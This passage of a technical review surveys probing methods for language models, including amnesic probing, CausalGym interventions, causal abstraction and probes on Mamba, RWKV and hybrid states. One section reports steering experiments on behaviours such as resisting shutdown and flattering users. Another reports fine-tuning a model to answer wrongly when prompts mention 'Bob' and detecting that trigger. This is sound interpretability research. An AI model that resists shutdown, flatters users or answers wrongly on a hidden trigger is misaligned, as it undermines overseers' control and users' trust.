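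Linear and non-linear probes both did worse on new collections, and no design was consistently best. The best score there, 0.520, came from a plain linear regression on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, although larger models had done better on familiar collections.

Some of the fall may come from the labels. One Portuguese collection based them on the level of the student's course, while an English one used rankings by 37 judges. If B1 means different things under these methods, even a perfect probe would lose points when moved between them. Holding back a collection often meant holding back a language as well, so the experiment can't separate the effects of language, topic and marking. It does show that testing a probe on random sentences from the same source isn't enough. The grammaticality probes of Wang and colleagues passed a stricter test, on sentences from a different source.

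### Removing what a probe has found

A probe that works on new text may still detect a property that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in 2021 by building training data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from networks trained on this data.

Researchers usually test whether a property matters by changing the model's states. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradient to correct an LSTM's states, and agreement improved. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead removes the information and measures what the model can no longer do.

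1. Fit a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech. For a property with two values, the probe has one direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state: h′ = h − (w · h) w.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered states. It may find the property in another direction, so remove that one too, and repeat.
4. Let the model continue from the altered states, and measure how much worse it predicts words.

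For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2, and step 2 gives h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The product w · h′ is now zero, as it is for every altered state, so the old probe can no longer distinguish them.

Elazar and colleagues found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily cause a large loss in performance. They concluded that probes do not always identify features that the model uses, whereas Giulianelli and colleagues had concluded that they can. Belinkov presents these conclusions as contrary, but the two studies measured different things. In Giulianelli and colleagues' study, the LSTM improved on sentences designed to test agreement, while its general ability to predict text hardly changed. A property such as grammatical number could matter a great deal for a few verbs but have little effect on an average over all words, so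 a model may use a property even if removing it causes only a small average loss.

A large loss is ambiguous too, because each removal also takes away anything else the network encodes in the same direction. After many removals, the damage may have little to do with the property. Researchers should therefore remove the same number of random directions for comparison. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, so a network that encodes the property non-linearly might still use it.

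### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested many hypotheses of this kind at once. It has 29 tasks on English grammar, all but one adapted from an earlier collection called SyntaxGym. Each task has a template that generates pairs of grammatical sentence openings that differ in one feature and need different continuations. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Other tasks concern negative polarity items and the gaps that words such as "who" leave later in a sentence.

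The test is whether a single direction in the hidden state controls the choice. The researchers run the model on the first opening, the base, and on the second, the source. They then replace the base's component along a direction a with the source's component:

h_new = h_base + (h_source · a − h_base · a) a

Everything else in h_base stays the same. If a encodes the subject's number, the model should now prefer "are" after "The author near the senators". The researchers measure the change with a log odds-ratio:

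effect = log [ P(is) / P(are) before × P(are) / P(is) after ]

Suppose "is" was six times as probable as "are" before the change, and "are" is twice as probable as "is" afterwards. The ratio is 6 × 2 = 12, and its natural logarithm is about 2.5. An effect of zero means nothing changed.

Arora and colleagues applied this to nine Pythia transformers with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared seven ways of finding the direction, three of which matter most here. A linear probe uses its own weights as the direction. Difference in means is the method Li and Kim later used for grammaticality. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the only one of the seven that learns from the model's output, freezes the model and adjusts the direction until swapping along it makes the desired word as probable as possible. For each method, the researchers took the largest effect at any sentence position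 in each layer, then averaged these effects over layers and tasks.

DAS might succeed because it can force any output, so they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to test for this. In the gender task, for example, they replaced the correct continuations "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give". There is no reason for a model to connect a man's name with "dog", so any effect on the control task comes from the method. Selectivity is again the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

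| Size of Pythia | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: means | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every size, and the linear probe came second. But much of the advantage of DAS disappeared after the correction, and from 160 million parameters upwards the probe was more selective. DAS even found effects in an untrained copy of the one-billion-parameter model, so an intervention needs the same baselines as a probe. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because some of its control effects were negative.)

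These results are encouraging for linear probes. At 6.9 billion parameters, a random direction had an effect of only 0.01, so the directions that probes find from hidden states alone do influence the model's predictions. In the two tasks that Arora and colleagues examined in detail, the probe and DAS also largely agreed on which positions in the sentence mattered in each layer. A probe, which takes little compute, could therefore narrow down where a more compute-intensive method has to search.

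However, linear discriminant analysis, which also learned from the labels to separate the two groups, had an effect of only 0.27 at the largest size. Muškardin and colleagues used the same method to separate automaton states, and it often did so perfectly. A direction can evidently be good for classifying states but not for controlling the model.

CausalGym tested nine Pythia models, all of them transformers, so its results may not hold for recurrent models. It also covers only two-valued features and linear directions, which would exclude a running count.

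### When the mapping is too flexible

DAS is based on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue that this standard, which seems much stricter than a probe's accuracy, is meaningless unless researchers limit how the network's parts may be matched to the algorithm's variables.

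Most studies match an algorithm's variables to a network's hidden state linearly, in effect by rotating the hidden state and swapping some of the rotated coordinates. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function φ instead. They compute φ(h) for two inputs, swap part of the results, and apply the inverse of φ. Their score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

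They prove that a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

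The proof relies on φ being able to identify the input from the state, which is possible if every input has its own state. φ can then rearrange the states so that each swap produces a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. In that case φ, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm. For the arithmetic networks, both the recursive and the cumulative strategy could then match the same GRU perfectly, so the original experiment's comparison between them would no longer be informative.

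The experiments suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has a variable for which of the two names is repeated, and Sutter and colleagues tried to find it in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, they reached 100% on untrained models, which cannot do the task. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

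Interventions are still worth using, partly because of other results in the same paper. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Linear maps also followed the 410-million-parameter model's real performance much more closely during training, and came near a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity, which probing researchers had also faced and never fully resolved.

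If a linear probe fails, the model may still encode the variable in a non-linear form that the probe cannot read. How much this matters depends on how common non-linear encoding is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, which would make linear maps a sensible default. But it also describes an exception that matters for a programme on recurrent models. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols stored them non-linearly.

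Linear maps can be misleading as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher expected. In one example, the subject's gender ended up controlling the number of the verb. But plain rotations could not recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more expressive maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is. A stricter definition assigns a separate block of the network to each variable, but researchers then have to find and justify the blocks. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a probe's score, provided that the map is simple, fails on untrained networks and works on new inputs.

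### Which checks a program can run for every pair

The checks differ mainly in what someone has to prepare. Some need only the labels and the model, while others need a new idea about what the hypothesis implies.

| Check | Automatic for every pair? | New work for each hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on an untrained copy | yes | none |
| Lookup of repeated test items | yes, and needed only once per set of labels | none |
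| Control task | yes, for properties of words | a suitable control for sentences or steps |
| Description length | yes | none |
| Test on a new collection of text | yes, once the labels exist | a second, independent source of labels |
| Removal of the probe's directions | yes, for the average loss on ordinary text | sentences on which the property should matter |
| Swapping a feature between two inputs | only with prepared pairs | pairs of inputs and the change in output to expect |
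| Training data in which the property never varies | no, each network needs retraining | a new training set |

Testing a hundred hypotheses on fifty models takes five thousand probe fits. Probes on untrained copies add another five thousand, and control tasks add five thousand more. These extra fits take little compute if the probes are linear, so a survey has little reason to omit either check. It would also have to correct for the number of tests. An untrained copy requires only the model's design, so that check works for any published recurrent model.

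Interventions need more thought, but most of it goes into each hypothesis rather than each pairing of a hypothesis with a model. CausalGym's templates took human effort once for each of 29 tasks, and the researchers then reused them on nine models. Researchers could use the same sentence pairs on a recurrent model, but they would have to decide which part of its recurrent state to swap.

Hypotheses are harder to check when they don't imply a particular change in the output. If a probe finds that a language model counts the words in a sentence, it isn't obvious what the model should do differently when a researcher raises the count from five to fifteen. It might give a higher probability to a full stop, but somebody has to think of that prediction before a program can test it.

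## Probing recent recurrent language models

Nearly all the recurrent networks described so far were Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs, which transformers later replaced in large language models. Since 2023 recurrence has returned in new models that also carry a fixed-size state from step to step, but their state is so much larger that researchers have to decide again where to attach a probe.

### How recurrence returned

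Transformers use attention to compare each token with every earlier one and draw on those that match best. They store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, whereas a recurrent model's state stays the same size. But the LSTM, a recurrent model, must process tokens one at a time during training because it computes its gates from the previous hidden state.

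The newer designs compute their gates from the current input and let the old state enter the update only linearly, so a computer can process all the steps of a training text in parallel. With small variations, they share one formula:

S_t = S_(t-1) A_t + v_t k_tᵀ

The state S_t is a matrix. The layer computes a value v_t and a key k_t from the current token and adds their product to the state, while A_t determines how much of the old state remains. To read the state, the layer computes a query q_t and multiplies the state by it: y_t = S_t q_t.

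The state works as a memory. Suppose it starts empty and the layer writes the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0), then the value (2, 4) under the key (0, 1), with no fading. The rows of the state are then (3, 2) and (5, 4). The query (1, 0) returns (3, 5), and the query (0, 1) returns (2, 4). Real keys overlap, so a query usually returns a mixture of the stored values.

The designs differ mainly in A_t. The table follows the formulas collected in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), which presents the latest version of RWKV, a family of recurrent language models. The table also includes Mamba-2, a state-space model, for comparison.

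| Design | What happens to the old state at each step |
|---|---|
| RWKV-5 | each column fades at a fixed rate |
| RWKV-6 and gated linear attention | each column fades at a rate that depends on the current token |
| Mamba-2 | the whole matrix fades at one rate that depends on the current token |
| Gated DeltaNet | the whole matrix fades, and the layer also erases part of what it stored under the current key |
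| RWKV-7 | each column fades at its own rate, and the layer also erases old content under a separate key |

In the original Mamba, every number in the state fades at its own rate. Another family, xLSTM, extends the LSTM with a matrix-valued memory.

Many recent models are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with attention layers. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) explains that recurrent layers track the state of a long text efficiently, while attention can retrieve exact content that is hard to compress into a fixed size. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs Mamba and attention side by side within each layer. Both models have open weights, as does Jamba, an earlier hybrid. *SketchSSM* (2026) measures the speed of three newer hybrids, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3.8 Flash-Next and GLM 5.3 Flash. Developers can also turn a finished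 transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers and training the result to imitate the original. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) does this with xLSTM.

### A larger state needs a larger probe

The LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues released carries 2 layers × 2 vectors × 650 units = 2,600 numbers from one word to the next. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba should carry about 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers in each of its 64 layers. Mamba-2 models can have far larger states. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gives the configurations of two of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Mistral's Codestral-Mamba. Each layer in these models has 128 heads, and each head has its own 64 × 128 state matrix, for a total of 1,048,576 numbers per layer.

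| Model | Numbers in one layer's output | Numbers in one layer's state | Layers | Numbers in the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulordava LSTM | 650 | 1,300 | 2 | 2,600 |
| Mamba-2.8B | about 2,560 | about 81,920 | 64 | about 5.2 million |
| Nvidia's Mamba-2 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 56 | 58.7 million |
| Codestral-Mamba | 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 64 | 67.1 million |

(The table leaves out the last few inputs to a short convolution, which the Mamba models also carry forward.) Gated DeltaNet falls in between. *SpecLA* (2026) describes a configuration with 32 heads of 128 × 128 entries, or 524,288 numbers in total.

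A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has 2,601 parameters when applied to the LSTM's whole state. For Mamba-2.8B, it has about 2,561 when applied to one layer's output, 81,921 for one layer's state and 5.2 million for the states of all layers.

A linear probe on the state has 81,921 parameters, so it can usually fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 81,921 examples. Few probing datasets are that large. The probe's score on new examples then depends heavily on how the researcher regularizes it, so control tasks matter much more for a probe on the state than for one on the output.

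Storage becomes a problem too. Ten thousand sentences of twenty tokens give 200,000 steps. At two bytes per number, the outputs of one layer of Nvidia's model take up 1.6 gigabytes, and the states of the same layer take up about 420 gigabytes. Testing a hypothesis about every step would mean recomputing the states whenever they are needed or storing only part of them.

One way to shrink the probe is to fit it to a single head, whose state has 8,192 numbers. Another is to read the state the way the layer does. The probe would learn one fixed query of 128 numbers and 64 weights for the result, a total of 192 weights per head. It could miss information spread over many keys, but it would be much less able to memorise labels.

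### The layer output or the recurrent state

Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, a vector that passes up through the network. A probe on the layer output reads this vector. The vector has the same form in a transformer, so researchers can run the same probe on both kinds of model and compare the scores. It contains only what the layer has read from its state at this step and what came up from the layers below.

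The state can contain much more than the output. In the example above, the output after the query (1, 0) is (3, 5), which doesn't show that the state also stores (2, 4). A model might also store whether the subject is singular or plural for twenty words and read it only at the verb. A probe on the output could miss this information in between, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had lost it. This was a minor concern in the LSTM, but in Nvidia's model one layer's state has 256 times as many numbers as its output.

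Probing the output is therefore better for comparing designs or finding out what information is available for the next prediction, while probing the state is better for testing what a recurrent model retains. Most researchers have so far probed the output.

### Three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether three methods developed on transformers also work on recurrent models. They chose Mamba and RWKV because strong pretrained versions were available, and excluded hybrids. For the closest comparison, they paired a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size that was also trained on the SlimPajama text collection.

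The first method is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or resisting shutdown. For each behaviour, they computed the difference between the mean activation at answers that showed it and the mean at answers that did not, then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model ran.

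Steering worked moderately well in both designs, and best in the middle layers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as flattering the user. Its effect was weaker but more consistent in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 than in Llama 2 of the same size.

Paulo and colleagues also computed the difference from the recurrent states and added it to those states. This changed behaviour too, and doing both at once had a slightly larger effect than either alone, though less than the sum of the two. In one example, they subtracted RWKV-5's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French", and added half of the difference just before the model's reply. When asked in English for a story about dogs, the model told it in French. This demonstration used single prompts, but it shows that a linear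 change to the state can control a property of the output.

The second method, the tuned lens, tests how early in the network a prediction forms. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear map with a bias term from the layer's output to the vector that the model uses to predict the next token. They did this for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4, all trained on the Pile, a text collection. As in transformers, predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, and they were better than those made by applying the model's own output layer directly to each layer's output.

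### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

The third method is the closest to diagnostic classification. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba and of BTLM for each of eleven tasks, training it to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then tested whether the correct answer could still be read from the layer output on prompts that mentioned "Bob".

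They fitted linear probes to easy questions in Alice's prompts, then tested them in Bob's prompts on hard questions that Alice and Bob answer differently. A probe that only detected the answer the model was about to give would therefore fail. The scores below are averages over the eleven tasks, on the same scale as Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probes, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Kind of probe | Mamba | BTLM |
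|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

(A contrast pair is the same question with each of the two possible answers. The last two methods use such pairs without being told which answer is right. For the fourth method, the paper's summary gives BTLM only 0.52, but the scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

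The probes did slightly better on Mamba with every method, but results varied widely between tasks. Averaged across the methods, the probes' score on Mamba was 0.92 for sentiment but 0.50 for modular arithmetic and for squaring, and the pattern was similar for BTLM. Mamba had hardly learned modular arithmetic, scoring 0.59 even on Alice's hard questions, so there was little for a probe to find.

The researchers also built a detector for prompts that make the model answer wrongly. They combined the probe scores from all layers and measured how far each new prompt lay from the easy Alice prompts. This time the scores were higher for BTLM, mostly between 0.81 and 0.85, than for Mamba, mostly around 0.79.

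The two models had similar sizes and the same source of training text, so the comparison is reasonably fair and provides good evidence that linear probes work about as well on Mamba's output as on a transformer's. The small differences are harder to attribute to recurrence, because the comparison included only one pretrained model of each design. The probes also did not use the recurrent state, and Paulo and colleagues recommended that later work try to extract information from it.

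### The position of an answer in twenty-one models

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) compared a much broader range of models, with six transformers, six hybrids and nine recurrent models, including three generations of Mamba, RWKV-7, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. They probed for one property, where in a long prompt the answer to a question appears.

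In one task, the prompt contained 35 key-value pairs, and the model had to give the value for one key. The target pair was in one of eleven positions, so guessing its position would be right 9.1% of the time. In the other task, the prompt contained thirteen documents, one of which answered the question. That document was in one of seven positions, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each layer's output at the last token of the prompt and ran controls with shuffled labels.

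The best layer's accuracy on the key-value task averaged 94.2% for transformers, 99.0% for hybrids and 65.0% for recurrent models. On the documents, the averages were 68.2%, 60.1% and 43.1%, respectively. The transformer averages exclude a 32-billion-parameter model that was much larger than the rest. Most of the gap comes from the middle of the prompt. When the target pair was at the centre, transformers averaged 88.2% and hybrids 98.2%, but recurrent models averaged only 40.7%. When it was at the end, all three averages exceeded 90%.

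These averages mix models with very different training. Five models of nearly the same size, all trained on the Pile, allow a better comparison.

| Model | Design | Key-value, best layer | Key-value, last layer | Documents, best layer | Documents, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | transformer | 99.8% | 85.9% | 63.9% | 45.1% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | transformer | 82.1% | 61.1% | 73.4% | 38.9% |
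| Mamba-2.8B | recurrent | 70.7% | 47.1% | 46.5% | 32.8% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | recurrent | 79.8% | 55.1% | 44.6% | 30.0% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | hybrid | 99.9% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 39.4% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the main difference between those models is that one has some attention layers. Adding them raised the best score from 79.8% to 99.9% on the key-value task and from 44.6% to 58.8% on the documents. But the two transformers, GPT-Neo and Pythia, differ by almost 18 points on the key-value task, nearly as much as Pythia and Mamba-2 do. If GPT-Neo had been the only transformer tested, there would have been hardly any difference between transformers and Mamba-2 on that task.

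The recurrent models also vary widely. On the key-value task, the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 reached 85.4%, more than the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, while DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, with 1.3 billion parameters each, reached only about 45%. Hoang and colleagues caution that their models differ in training history as well as design, so these figures don't show that RWKV-7's update rule is better. Size also matters, as doubling the number of parameters raised the best score by about 12 points in both Mamba and Mamba-2.

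Accuracy peaked before the last layer in every model and on both tasks, usually between one third and two thirds of the way up. In Mamba-2.8B, it then fell by 23.6 points on the key-value task. A benchmark like Holmes, which records only the last layer, would have missed much of what these models encode.

The meaning of a low score is less certain. A model needs only the value to answer the question, not its position in the list. Attention fetches the value from a particular position, so traces of that position may well end up in the output. A recurrent model could store the value without recording its position. Since these probes read only the layer output, they can't show whether the position was missing from the state or just not read from it.

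### Probes on the state itself

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, probed both the layer outputs and the final recurrent state of the smallest Mamba model, which has 130 million parameters. One task was to separate acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones in the CoLA dataset. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A probe on the average of the layer outputs scored 0.253. A probe on the final recurrent state scored exactly 0 in all three repetitions, because it labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable.

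Their explanation is that the state vectors of different sentences point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means the same direction). This could account for the failure, but it doesn't show that the state lacks the information. Vectors can point in nearly the same direction because they share one large component, and the informative differences may remain after subtracting the average vector and rescaling the rest. The same kind of probe on the same kind of vector also correctly classified the sentiment of 79.0% of film reviews, compared with 84.4% for the averaged outputs. That result came from a single run, but it would be impossible if the vectors were really constant.

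Wagh and Singh also averaged the 16 numbers in each channel before fitting the probe. Mamba combines these numbers using weights that change from token to token, so a plain average may cancel out information the model would have used. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what recurrent states contain, though it is a useful warning about data preparation.

Yarden and colleagues had more success with the two large Mamba-2 models. They studied why Mamba often fails to find an entry in a synthetic phone book. The usual explanation is that a fixed-size state can't hold the whole book. To rule this out, they named the wanted person before the phone book, so the model had to retain only one number. Accuracy still fell as the book got longer. But when they put the word "target" in front of the right entry, the accuracy of Nvidia's model on long books more than doubled.

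They then used probes in three places to find out where the process breaks down.

1. To test the recurrent state, they replaced the phone numbers with twenty professions and fitted a probe at each layer to predict the target's profession from the flattened state at later entries. With the word "target", the profession was easier to decode and became decodable in earlier layers.
2. To test the token representations, they fitted probes to distinguish the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of other entries. With the word "target", this was possible after one or two layers. Without it, the probes' performance levelled off only after nearly ten.
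3. To test the gates, which control how strongly each token is written into the state, they fitted the same kind of probe to each layer's gate values. These values reflected the difference several layers later than the token representations did.

In some layers, therefore, a probe can detect from the token representation that the entry is relevant, but this doesn't yet affect the gates. Yarden and colleagues confirmed through interventions that the gates affect accuracy. They ran the model on input without the word "target" but copied in the gate values for the ten digits from a run with it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the easier version, and the reverse swap lowered it. Multiplying the ten gate values by a constant brought accuracy close to 100%.

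This is the most complete probing study of a recent recurrent model so far. It combines probes on the state, the output and the gates with a causal test, much as the studies of the Gulordava LSTM did collectively. However, with twenty professions and a million numbers per layer, each probe on the state had about 21 million weights, and the researchers needed a second graphics processor to fit them. The task is also artificial, and both models are versions of Mamba-2.

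### What the state contributes in a hybrid

In a hybrid, information about earlier text can be in the recurrent state, in the KV cache or in both. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by running each model on a context, keeping only the recurrent state or only the KV cache, and then asking a question.

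With only the KV cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a small dictionary or a list, but with only the recurrent state, their accuracy fell to zero. When the models were instructed to answer in a certain language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of their accuracy, while the KV cache alone preserved about 1%. With the KV cache alone, the model could still name the requested language when asked, but it answered in English.

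Deleting one store puts the model in an unnatural condition, so the researchers also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second. This result fits well with the French story that Paulo and colleagues got by editing RWKV's state.

The recurrent state also seems to preserve the general subject of a text better than its exact words. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", a model with only the recurrent state often answered that "sleep" had been in the list. With only the KV cache, it answered correctly.

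Removing whole groups of layers gives a similar but less absolute division. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that removing attention damaged question answering by retrieval more than removing the recurrent layers did (5.3 against 1.5 in loss), while removing the recurrent layers did more damage to ordinary text prediction (3.7 against 1.3). The recurrent layers may still contribute to retrieval, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that they build the query that attention uses for the lookup.

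These results suggest hypotheses to test on a hybrid's state, such as whether it encodes the reply's language, style or general topic. They don't show that the state lacks exact facts, because a model may hold information it never uses. Afendulev and colleagues make this point and leave trained probes on each store to future work.

### Whether the results agree across designs

In these studies, linear methods work on the layer outputs of recurrent models, usually best in the middle layers. Both findings also hold for transformers. Results for the recurrent state are mixed. Probing it was nearly useless in the smallest Mamba but informative in two models about sixty times larger. The difference could be due to model size or to whether the state was averaged or flattened, and nobody has yet tried both averaging and flattening on the same model.

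The clearest difference between designs is that attention makes an answer's position easier to decode. Training data and size can't easily explain this, because the difference remains between Mamba-2 and its hybrid version. But the comparison rests on one training run of each design.

Another well-matched pair became available in 2026: Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, which comes from the same family of training recipes. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares their behaviour by examining which tokens each design predicts better. The same pair would also suit a comparison of probe scores.

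Coverage is very uneven. Hoang and colleagues tested many models for a single property, and Paulo and colleagues tested eleven tasks on one recurrent model. None of these studies includes an xLSTM, and the only one that tests grammar uses the smallest Mamba. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists how recurrent models store and update information in their states as an open question.

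## Automating the search for hypotheses

In the studies of recent recurrent models, researchers chose each property before fitting a probe for it, so properties they did not think of went untested. Hupkes described this limit for diagnostic classification in general. Several methods now automate part of the researchers' work. Some collect sentences for testing a known idea, while others search a network's states for variables that nobody has named.

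### Agreement tests harvested from treebanks

Gulordava and colleagues used a program to find the constructions for their agreement tests instead of choosing them by hand. The program searched treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, in four languages.

1. Collect pairs of word types that have a direct grammatical link, such as a noun and a verb, together with the types of the main words in between. Each such pattern is a candidate construction.
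2. Keep only examples with at least three words between the two linked words.
3. Discard a construction unless the two words have the same number in every example. Verbs and their objects drop out here, because "sees" can take a singular or a plural object, while subjects and verbs stay.
4. Keep the constructions with at least ten singular and ten plural examples.

The table shows the yield and the accuracy of three models on the nonsense versions of the sentences. The 5-gram model predicts words from counts of sequences of up to five words, and the restricted LSTM receives only five words at a time.

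| Language | Constructions | Original sentences | 5-gram model | Restricted LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8 | 119 | 52.8% | 78.0% | 85.5% |
| English | 2 | 41 | 43.4% | 58.2% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 18 | 373 | 61.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 21 | 442 | 56.8% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

The 5-gram model did badly on all four test sets, so counting word sequences is not enough to pass them. But in Russian, the restricted LSTM came within about three points of the full one. A high Russian score is therefore weak evidence that a network can carry grammatical number over a long distance, even though the same program produced all four sets.

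The program found only two constructions in English, because English words show so little agreement. One was the familiar agreement between a subject and its verb across an embedded clause. The other was agreement between two verbs joined by a conjunction, which also appeared in the other three languages. On the first construction, the LSTMs did better with the original sentences than with the nonsense ones (89.6% against 68.7%), but on the second they did worse (67.5% against 82.5%). With 41 original sentences in all, it is hard to tell whether this reversal is meaningful.

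The program can discover where a language requires agreement in number, but the researchers had already decided to look for it. The program fills in the details of that one hypothesis and supplies the test items. These items work for any language model that gives probabilities for words, so they could be used on Mamba or RWKV.

### Template sentences and shallow shortcuts

A treebank may contain too few examples of rare structures, so researchers often generate sentences from templates, as Lakretz and colleagues did. These sentences are much more alike than those in ordinary text, and a model may be able to tell them apart without any grammar. Kodner and Gupta (2020) demonstrated this in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, using a test that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen had published the year before.

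The test concerned relative clauses. In "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", the cake is the object of the clause, and in "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers", the baker is its subject. Prasad and colleagues trained an LSTM language model further on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much its surprisal fell on 50 new sentences (surprisal is the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, usually averaged over its words). They used seven sentence types and 75 LSTMs. Surprisal fell most on new sentences of the same type, which they took as evidence that the LSTMs represent the structure of the clauses.

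Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with two models that could not have used that structure. One was an n-gram model, which only counts sequences of up to four words. For six of the seven types, it too improved more on sentences of the same type, probably because some sequences, such as "that the", occur in one kind of clause and never in another.

The second baseline used LSTMs trained on normal text, but the word order of the 20 extra sentences was scrambled. The effect again appeared for six of the seven types. These LSTMs may well have learned some grammar from the normal text, but the scrambled sentences could only teach them which words were likely, which was enough to produce the effect.

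Both baselines showed smaller effects than the original LSTMs, so the LSTMs may still have learned something about structure. But Prasad and colleagues had not specified how large an effect would count as evidence, and either baseline would have met their criterion.

This was a test of behaviour, but a probe fitted to template sentences could rely on the same shortcuts. An n-gram model takes very little computation, so a program could run one on every template-made test set before anyone uses the set to probe a network. This check would not catch every shortcut, since the two baselines succeeded in different ways.

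### Extracting a program from a recurrent network

Researchers who use harvested sentences and templates still have to supply the hypothesis. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which automates that step for small recurrent networks. MIPS trains a network on a task, extracts the algorithm the network has learned and writes it in Python.

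1. Train a recurrent network with the form h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t) and y_t = g(h_t), where f and g are small feed-forward networks. MIPS tries larger and larger designs, with five training runs each, until one gets every test answer right. It then searches for the smallest design that still does.
2. Simplify the weights. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, so MIPS transforms the hidden state to reduce the interactions between its dimensions, and rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
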